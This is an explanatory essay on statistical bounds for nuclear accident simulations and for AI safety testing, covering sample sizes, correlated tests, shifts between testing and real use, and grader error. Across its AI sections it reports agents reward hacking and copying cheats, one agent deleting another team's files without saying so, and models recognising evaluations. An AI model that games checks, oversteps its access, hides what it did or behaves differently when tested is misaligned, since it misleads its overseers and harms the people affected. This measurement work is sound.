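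Conformal prediction also needs 59 fresh runs to set a limit that covers 95% of future errors with 95% confidence. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this problem for surrogate models.

A limit on the temperature combines the limit on the surrogate's error with a limit on its predictions. One cautious way to combine them is to let 2.5% of cases exceed each limit. The surrogate's 97.5th percentile takes almost no time to calculate, and a limit that covers 97.5% of errors with 95% confidence takes 119 fresh runs of the code. With the same confidence, at most 5% of the code's results lie above the sum of the two limits.

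Suppose the temperatures are normally distributed with a mean of 1,500 °F and a standard deviation of 100 °F, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of only 10 °F. The surrogate's 97.5th percentile is about 1,695 °F and the largest of 119 errors averages about 26 °F, so the bound is about 1,721 °F. Wilks' method gives an average bound of about 1,712 °F from 93 runs, without a surrogate. Even a very accurate surrogate may therefore bring no benefit if the analyst allows for its error in this way, without assuming anything about how the errors behave. The large savings in other studies depend on such assumptions.

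Conformal methods reached nuclear engineering only recently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) reported no known use of them in the field. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) applied one to the swelling of metal under neutron irradiation. The method ranks errors on a logarithmic scale, so its intervals widen as predicted swelling increases. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) adapts the approach to a family of polynomial surrogates.

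### Placing new runs near the limit

A fixed design uses many runs on inputs that clearly lead to moderate temperatures. An adaptive design starts with a small set of runs, fits a Gaussian process to them, and uses it to choose the next run. A common rule divides the distance between the predicted temperature and the acceptance limit by the standard deviation of the prediction, and picks the input with the smallest ratio. With a limit of 2,200 °F, a prediction of 2,150 °F with a standard deviation of 50 °F has a ratio of 1, and a prediction of 1,900 °F with a standard deviation of 60 °F has a ratio of 5. The first input is much more likely to have a true temperature above the limit, so the code runs there next.

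The analyst refits the surrogate after each run and often stops when every ratio in a large random set of inputs is at least 2. Each input then has at most a 2.3% chance, according to the surrogate, of being on the wrong side of the limit. To estimate a percentile instead of an exceedance probability, the analyst can replace the limit with the current estimate of the percentile and update it after each run.

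Such designs can save many runs, but their stopping rule relies on the surrogate's own standard deviations, so they may never sample a hot region that the early runs missed. The chosen runs are also not a random sample, so neither Wilks' formula nor ordinary conformal prediction applies to them. The simplest remedy is to set aside a separate random sample for checking. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) combines an adaptive Gaussian process with conformal calibration and derives failure probabilities from the calibrated predictions rather than from the Gaussian process alone.

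### A 2026 comparison with Wilks' method

Yu and colleagues compared 59 runs under Wilks' method with a designed set of 72 runs for a fairly small break with only low-pressure injection available. Five of the 59 runs exceeded the study's 600 °C limit, so the case failed the 95/95 test. They combined Wilks' formula with Latin hypercube sampling, so the stated confidence does not strictly apply, but five exceedances are far too many for this to change the result.

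For the second set, Yu and colleagues first reduced the 46 inputs to five, keeping those with a correlation of more than 0.2 with the lowest water level in the core. In a random sample of 59 runs, an input with no effect has about a 13% chance of passing such a threshold, so some of the five may have passed by chance. They then moved three of the inputs, one at a time, √3 standard deviations above and below the mean, which gives six combinations. They ran each combination with every pairing of four delays for stopping the main pumps and three pressures for starting the injection, 72 runs in total.

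Twelve of these exceeded the limit, and the weighted probability of staying below it was 0.8333. The implied exceedance probability of 16.7% is almost twice the 8.5% observed in the first set. Chance could barely explain the difference, since the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for five exceedances in 59 runs is 17.0%.

The design could also explain the result. The break size is uniform between 3 and 8 inches, so √3 standard deviations below the mean is exactly 3 inches, the smallest break in the range. The study found the highest temperatures at the smallest breaks. With equal weights, the six combinations preserve the mean and variance of each input, and the 3-inch break has one-sixth of the total probability. If all 12 exceedances came from that combination, the probability of compliance would be 5/6, or 0.8333, whatever weights the delays and pressures had. A design that preserves means and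 variances can therefore give a tail probability that is far off, and the analyst has no confidence level by which to judge it.

Yu and colleagues instead used a surrogate to look for the most dangerous combination of inputs. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the 59 runs. When they ran the code with the combination it identified, the temperature passed 1,000 °C, the highest value the simulation could handle. To estimate the probability of that combination, they found the share of the 59 runs close to each of the five input values and multiplied the shares, which gave a rough figure of 4 in 100,000. The temperature came from the code itself, so any error in the random forest could only have made them miss a more dangerous combination.

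## How many AI tests are needed to bound a failure rate

Testing an AI system on randomly drawn tasks poses the same statistical problem as running an accident code with random inputs. Each test corresponds to a run, and each failure to an exceedance. If the tasks are drawn independently from those the system will be given in use, the Clopper-Pearson limit bounds the failure rate just as it bounds the exceedance probability.

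### The rule of three

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, the same formula as for code runs with no failures. For more than a few dozen tests, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses.

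If the developer allows one failure, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and with two it rises to about 6.3. The exact counts come from the binomial sum for higher orders:

| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure | Tests with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
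| One in a million | About 3.0 million | About 4.7 million | About 6.3 million |

Allowing some failures makes a good system more likely to pass. If the required failure rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.02%, the system gets through 2,995 tests without a failure only 55% of the time. With 6,294 tests and two permitted failures, it passes 87% of the time.

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same limit to certify control policies learned by trial and error. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The paper also suggests adding episodes only while certification still looks achievable from the early results. This reduces the number of tests, but the developer has to account in advance for the extra chances to pass, as with code runs.

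### What 49 right answers out of 50 show

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Each agent was a language model with software that let it run code and, in one version of the test, search the web. With web search, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, an error rate of 2%. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which 50 problems would produce at most one error only 5% of the time:

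(1 − p)<sup>50</sup> + 50 × p × (1 − p)<sup>49</sup> = 0.05

The solution is p = 9.1%, so the test cannot rule out an error rate of about one in eleven. Even with 50 right answers, the limit would have been 5.8%.

Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, which gives an upper limit of 17.4% on its failure rate. It and GPT-6 Astra differed on three problems, all of which Astra solved. If the two agents were equally good, three differences would all favour the same agent one time in four, so fifty problems are too few to settle which is better.

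Marking mistakes also matter in a sample this small. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. Leaving two such mistakes uncorrected would have raised the limit from 9.1% to 14.8%. The calculation also assumes that the problems are a random sample, but they came from invited experts.

### Why the usual error bars mislead

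Many evaluations report an error bar based on the normal distribution. For an observed failure rate f in n tests, the 95% interval is

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

For Astra's result, this interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, but an error rate can't be negative. The one-sided version, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, gives an upper limit of 5.3%. However, an agent with a true error rate of 5.3% would get at least 49 problems right about 25% of the time, so the limit has about 75% confidence instead of 95%.

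The formula doesn't work when there are no failures. It gives an estimated failure rate of zero with an error bar of zero width, so the result looks certain no matter how few tests were run.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true accuracies drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, and the formula is at its worst near the two ends, where most safety tests lie. If the true failure rate is 1%, the interval from 100 tests contains it only about 63% of the time, because 37% of the time the tests produce no failures and the interval misses the true rate.

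Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary. This advice is reasonable for reporting accuracy on many benchmarks, where the intervals need to be right only on average. For certification, the Wilson formula is slightly too lenient. Its one-sided limit falls below 5% after 52 tests without a failure, but a system with a failure rate of exactly 5% passes all 52 tests 6.9% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

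### Bounding severity with the worst score

A pass/fail count discards information when a grader can rate how bad each response is. If the grader scores severity from 0 to 1, the highest of 59 scores is a 95/95 tolerance limit on severity, just as the hottest of 59 runs is a limit on temperature. If the highest score is 0.42, the developer can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of tasks would score 0.42 or less.

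Wilks' method suits severity scores because it uses only their ranking, so the worst score is meaningful even if equal steps in score don't represent equal increases in harm. An average severity is meaningful only if the step from 0.2 to 0.4 represents as much harm as the step from 0.6 to 0.8, which few graders could guarantee.

Graders often use only a few values. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader that gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counts 0.75 or more as harmful. Tied scores do not invalidate the bound, provided that coverage includes results equal to it. Recording the scores, rather than only passes and failures, lets readers apply different thresholds for harm. If the worst of 59 scores is 0.5, the system meets the 95/95 standard with a threshold of 0.75 but fails it with a threshold of 0.5.

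Some kinds of severity can be measured without human judgement. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies responses that run on far too long, and measures severity by the number of tokens (word fragments) in a response. The longest of 59 responses would give a 95/95 upper limit on that number.

A first-order bound is the worst score in the sample, so it becomes useless if the grader mistakenly gives one response the top severity score. A developer who expects occasional grading mistakes can plan for 93 tests and use the second-worst score as the bound. Neither bound limits how bad the remaining 5% of responses can be. Extending the first-order bound to 99.9% of tasks, still with 95% confidence, takes 2,995 tests.

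### Failures per use and failures in total

The 5% in reactor licensing applies only after a pipe has broken, which is very rare, whereas an AI system's failure rate usually applies to every use. A developer who has proved a limit of 0.1%, fifty times stricter than the reactor standard, must still allow for up to 1,000 expected failures in a million uses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares this level of reliability, 99.9%, with 99.999%, at which 10 failures would be expected in a million uses.

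A 5% limit could still be defensible for an AI system that acts only in a rare emergency, such as one that takes over when the normal controls fail. The expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the number of times the system acts and by the harm each failure does.

Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. The model would average one harmful response a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

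A single user can also repeat a request until it works. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models. With Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of the requests succeeded when the model always chose the most likely next token, and 74% succeeded at least once when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request. A test that tries each prompt once does not measure the risk from a persistent user. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates certificates for a related case, where an agent has a fixed number of attempts at a task with many steps. It warns that the certificates depend on modelling assumptions that the audits do not test.

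Suppose a developer wants at least a 95% chance that a deployment of m uses will have no failure at all, and wants to show this with 95% confidence. The failure rate p must satisfy (1 − p)<sup>m</sup> ≥ 0.95, and the number of clean tests must satisfy

n ≥ m × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4 × m

This is the same calculation that gives 59 runs, but with each run replaced by a whole deployment. Before a deployment of a million uses, about 58 million tests would have to be run without a failure.

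### The bounds developers have published

Public test sets are far smaller than this. Kaur calculates that if a model gave no harmful responses to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the upper limit on its harm rate would be 0.57%. For the largest of the eight sets in the study, which has 2,100 items, the limit would be 0.14%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to AdvBench 59% of the time.

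Few developers publish the numbers needed to calculate a limit. In nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one measure with exact counts of both harmful results and tests. One of the nine, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives an upper limit of 2.8% per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response.

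OpenAI stated a much lower limit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers audited about 700,000 conversations from after the model's release and found none. On the paper's assumptions, this rules out any new type that occurs in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or about one in 35,000.

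The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004% for the same number of conversations. The published limit is almost seven times higher for two reasons. First, Williams and colleagues assume that the audit is certain to notice a behaviour only if it appears at least ten times. Second, they allow for up to ten new types and divide the permitted 5% error among them, leaving 0.5% for each. The limit is therefore the rate at which fewer than ten cases would appear in only 0.5% of samples. The same calculation gives the confidence of a tenth-order Wilks bound.

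The weak point is the assumption that ten cases are always enough for the audit. The evidence for it is one behaviour in an earlier model, which used its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The audit would have found this before release, but the behaviour was fairly common, and ten cases of a subtler deception could all go unnoticed.

### What testing alone can show

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. But a large developer could run enough tests for the upper end of that range, since 299,572 tests without a failure bound the rate at one in 100,000 and OpenAI audited more than twice as many conversations. Bounding the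 rate at one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

Checking the answers would take more resources than running the system. GPT-6 Astra's 50 physics problems cost about $2.33 each to run, so three million would cost about $7 million. A typical problem takes a world expert up to a day to solve without AI, so solving three million independently could take about 12,000 years of expert work.

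Two papers from 1993 described the same limits for safety-critical software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot establish the reliability such software needs. For flight controls, the target is around one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A developer could test many copies at once, but their combined testing time would still have to reach three billion hours.

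Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion. They also pointed out that, without other evidence, software that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again. With a uniform prior, the equivalent result for AI tests is that after n clean tests, the chance that the next m uses are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean tests, that chance is about 50% for the next 1,000 uses and 0.1% for the next million.

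As with accident codes, getting a lower limit from the same number of tests requires more information than a record of random passes and failures, as well as new assumptions.

### Making rare failures easier to find

Importance sampling, which some analysts use with accident codes, also works for language models. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful responses more often, then weighted the responses to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses, although 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

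This requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to a single prompt. The estimate can miss a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces, as an accident analyst can miss a hot region. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies the same idea to the choice of inputs, sampling more heavily from those on which the model tends to fail.

Eshra and colleagues estimate small probabilities in stages. Suppose 10% of random prompts produce responses of more than 1,000 tokens. The tester varies those prompts, keeps only the variants whose responses also exceed 1,000 tokens, and finds that 10% of those responses exceed 4,000. The probability of exceeding 4,000 is then about 10% × 10%, or 1%, and each further stage can reduce it tenfold. They tested 12 models, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary,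 so the probabilities can be used to compare models but do not predict failures in use.

Skilled attacks can be more informative than random prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With random prompts, it would take about 4,400 without a harmful response to shift the odds between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05% by the same factor. The tester has to measure the 90% success rate on models known to be unsafe, and the result is evidence about whether a model can do something harmful, not how often it will.

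### Extrapolating from the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks in large deployments from much smaller tests. For each test prompt they find the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response. A prompt that produced a harmless response in the test may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful one, so these probabilities give information about the risk even when the test has no failures.

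The forecast uses the ten riskiest prompts. It converts each prompt's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should follow a straight line. Extending that line gives the score that one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

As an invented example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a harmful-response probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, with this tenfold increase in prompts. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. Developers could therefore detect this risk from a test of 1,000 prompts, even though the test would almost certainly produce no harmful responses.

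Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts made by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

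The method assumes that the tail continues along the line and that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on toxic prompts from real users, defining the risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose to illustrate a large error.

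The forecast can fail if the tail curves away from the line, or if deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test sample missed. The earlier study may have avoided the second problem because a model wrote all the prompts for each substance from the same instruction. Real users' prompts vary much more. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

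Tail extrapolation is useful for deciding where to look for failures. It is a much weaker basis for certification than a test count, because it has no guaranteed confidence level and can greatly underestimate the failure rate.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian prior can reduce the number of tests needed, but most assessors don't know enough to justify a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements of belief and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

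*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts from a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very small value ε. The assessor wants to show that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit b. After n clean tests, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a bad system is hardest to detect. The confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least

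θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − b)<sup>n</sup>]

For a limit of 0.1% and an ε of 0.01%, reaching 95% takes these numbers of clean tests:

| Prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01% | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Without a prior, the rule of three requires 2,995 tests. An assessor who starts 50% confident needs more, because the least favourable prior puts the other 50% just above the limit. One who starts 90% confident needs less than a third as many as the rule of three, but the number is still inversely proportional to the limit. It is about 830,000 for a limit of one in a million, with ε again a tenth of the limit.

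The reduction in tests therefore depends on the evidence for the prior confidence. For conventional software, an assessor might point to a simple design or a proof that the program is correct. It is harder to see what would justify 90% confidence, before any tests, that a large language model has a very low failure rate. With 95% prior confidence, no tests would be needed at all.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under this approach, there are some prior beliefs for which no number of clean tests can restore the required confidence after a single failure. This can happen when the prior belief allows the software to be perfect. The least favourable prior then puts all of the prior confidence θ at a failure rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. An assessor who can justify a lowest credible failure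 rate above zero avoids this result, because a failure then rules out only part of the prior confidence.

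## When AI tests do not support the bound

If an AI system passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. This assumes that the tests are independent, the test tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks in use, the system behaves the same way in both settings, the grader detects every failure, and the developer releases the same system it tested. AI testing often breaks one or more of these assumptions, and a short calculation can usually show how much this changes the limit.

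### Related tests count for less

Developers often write one scenario and test several versions of it, or run the same prompt several times. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too, so ten tests of one scenario give less evidence than one test of each of ten scenarios.

Suppose the tests come in groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two tests in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Count each failure as 1 and each pass as 0. If the failure rate is p, each result has a variance of p(1 − p), and two results in the same group have a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding up the m variances and m(m − 1) covariances gives the variance of the number of failures in a group:

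m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Separate groups are independent, so their variances simply add. The total for n tests is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for n independent tests. Dividing by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would measure the failure rate equally precisely:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the 300 clean tests consist of 30 groups of ten and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The tests are then worth about 55 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 5.3%.

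The effective sample size gives only an approximate limit, because its formula matches the variance, while the limit depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Suppose each group is equally likely to give ten identical results or ten independent ones. The correlation is again 0.5, but the exact limit is only 1.9%. In the least favourable pattern for this correlation, failures occur five or six to a group, and the limit is 5.4%. The effective sample size gives a limit close to this worst case, so it is a sensible choice for a safety claim.

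A clean sample contains no information about ρ, since every result is the same. The developer can estimate ρ from an earlier version or a similar model that failed more often. Without such data, the developer can safely count each group as one test, in which case 30 clean groups give a limit of 9.5%.

Adding tests to the same groups hardly helps. If ρ is 0.5, 30 groups give at most as much information as 60 independent tests, however often the developer repeats them. Writing 300 separate scenarios takes more work, but running each one once requires no more runs than repeating 30 scenarios ten times, and it supports the 1% bound.

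### A cheating rate from 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task by cheating. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

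The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, so each model gets at least 125 runs. The published rate is the mean across the 25 scenarios, and it ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, so there must be more than 125 runs per model, because 125 equally weighted runs could only give multiples of 0.8%.

One cheat in 125 independent runs would give an upper limit of 3.7%. For a claim about new scenarios, however, only the 25 scenarios count as observations. Astra's rate is above zero, so it cheated in at least one of them. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the upper limit on the share of scenarios in which Astra would cheat at least once under the same testing would be at least 17.6%. For a model that never cheated, the limit would still be 11.3%.

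Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate. If that interval reflects only the randomness of repeated runs, it is too narrow to support a claim about scenarios that Gray Swan did not write. The benchmark can easily distinguish a rate of 0.8% from one of 62.8%, but it is far too small to certify that a rate is low.

The same problem can go unnoticed when the number of tests is very large. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, aimed at 44 specific behaviours, an average of about 41,000 attempts per behaviour. If the attempts were spread evenly and the correlation within a behaviour were only 0.01, all 1.8 million would provide about as much evidence about harmful behaviour in general as 4,400 independent attempts.

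### Agents that copy one another

Tests can also become dependent while they are running, if agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer. In the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

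Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, when the honest agents were silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 results showed cheating. A tester who used only the second problem, and treated those results as independent, would have calculated an upper limit of 0.1% on the cheating rate.

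Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 tests with an accepted cheat in view, and it reported the faulty test every time. If the tests were independent, the 95% upper limit on its cheating rate would be 3.5%. But Vaid's usual design for 84 tests is 14 problems repeated six times each, and counting each problem once raises the limit to 19.3%. The result is good evidence that this model differs from GPT-5.6 Luna, but much weaker evidence that it would almost never cheat on a new problem.

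Starting every test in a fresh session with no shared files prevents copying. The fresh session matters because earlier experience can carry over. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammate's work to copy, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%.

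If the agents will work in teams after release, the developer should treat a whole team as one test and run many separate teams. Isolating the agents would remove the influence they have on each other, which the developer needs to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of 256-agent teams would go wrong, the developer has to run 59 teams without a failure, which takes about 15,000 agents.

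### Tests that differ from use

A limit on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the tests came from, and a small change in conditions can alter the rate substantially. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that saw no teammates' work cheated in 4 of 68 cases. With one added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68.

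NPR reported a dispute of this kind in November 2026, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots, and 14% of their October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Testing only on the web interface, which is closer to what an ordinary voter uses, would have avoided the argument.

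Even a perfect random sample goes out of date when people start asking about different things. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of 250,000 conversations from one week were about elections or voting. On Election Day, the share in the US was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

If no type of task is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, and the failure rate for each type stays the same, the overall failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in the tests. Suppose a developer had used a random sample of October's conversations to show a limit of 0.1%. If the true rate was 0.1% and all the failures were in election conversations, about 20% of those conversations failed. On Election Day, the overall rate would then be about 1%, with no change to the model. If use includes a type of task that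 the tests left out, this rule gives no limit.

Developers can address this by sampling each important type of task separately. A random sample of 300 October conversations would contain between one and two about elections on average, and 22% of such samples would contain none. If the developer instead runs 368 tests on election conversations and 368 on everything else, and none fail, it can be at least 95% confident that both failure rates are below 1%. The overall limit then stays at 1% even if the mix of the two types changes, as long as the conversations within each type do not.

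### Hand-written and adversarial tests

Experts choose test questions that are important or likely to cause trouble, so the error rate on those questions can be much higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 workshop in which more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models and rated the 130 answers. No formula can turn the share of bad answers into a failure rate for voters, because nobody knows how often voters ask questions like each of the 26.

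Such a test can show that a particular failure exists and how serious it is. A wrong answer about identification for absentee ballots needs correcting even if few people ask about it. Hand-written questions can also show whether models are improving. Before the 2026 midterms, States United's *AI and Elections* found that AI platforms were becoming more accurate, though ChatGPT and Google AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers. If a model's answers vary, the developer needs several answers to each question to learn how it usually responds, but repeated answers to the same question form a group and do not replace more questions.

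In an adversarial test, the failure rate depends on the attackers as well as the model. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, or 3.4%, succeeded. The company's tracker lists a contest with 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If only those people had taken part, the success rate would have been higher against the same models. Contests like these reveal which attacks work and how much effort they take, which a random sample of ordinary use would almost never show.

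The limit from an adversarial test applies to ordinary use only if ordinary tasks fail no more often than the attacks do. The test then serves as a worst case, like the pessimistic assumptions in a reactor analysis. But a model can give a wrong answer to someone who just asks when the polls close. Difficulty can also cause failures without an attacker. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder variants.

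### Models that recognise a test

A language model's response can change if the prompt contains signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial story or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave, whereas an accident code calculates the same temperature from the same inputs whether the run is for a licence application or for practice.

Evidence grew in 2026 that some models recognise evaluations. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic published in March on this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model in November, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. A model that recognises a test could behave better in it than elsewhere, though recognition alone does not show that it does.

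Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests as tests and never fails those, while in the rest it fails as often as it does in use. The failure rate in the tests is then a tenth of the real one, so a limit of 1% in the tests means a limit of about 10% in use. Ten times as many tests would bring the limit in use back to about 1%, but the developer could rely on that only by knowing that the model recognised 90% of them. If it recognises all of them, three million tests without a failure are no better evidence than 300. Since the developer doesn't know what share the model recognises, running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem.

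A model's written reasoning can show that it has recognised a test, but reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

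Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations and including the same tools and files the model has in real use. They can then ask a second model to tell the tests from real use. If the second model does no better than guessing, few obvious signs probably remain, although the model under test might still notice some that the second model missed.

The most direct solution is to check a random sample of real use. Williams and colleagues did this by auditing about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from after a release. But any failures found this way have already affected someone. A developer can reduce the harm by releasing the system to a small group first and auditing that use before a wider release, though the first users may not be typical of later ones.

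### Failures that the grader misses

If a grader catches only a share s of failures, a system with a failure rate of p produces recorded failures at a rate of s × p. A clean sample limits s × p, so the developer has to divide that limit by s to get the limit on p. With s = 0.7, a limit of 1% becomes 1.4%, and the developer needs 427 clean tests instead of 299 to bring it back to 1%.

The value of s is also estimated from a sample. Suppose a developer gives the grader 20 known failures and it catches 14. The estimate is 0.7, but s could plausibly be below 0.5. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for s and another 2.5% for the recorded failure rate. The lower limit on s is then 0.457, and the upper limit on the recorded failure rate after 300 tests with no recorded failures is 1.22%. Dividing the second limit by the first gives a true failure rate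 of up to 2.7%, almost twice the 1.4% the developer would get by treating 0.7 as exact.

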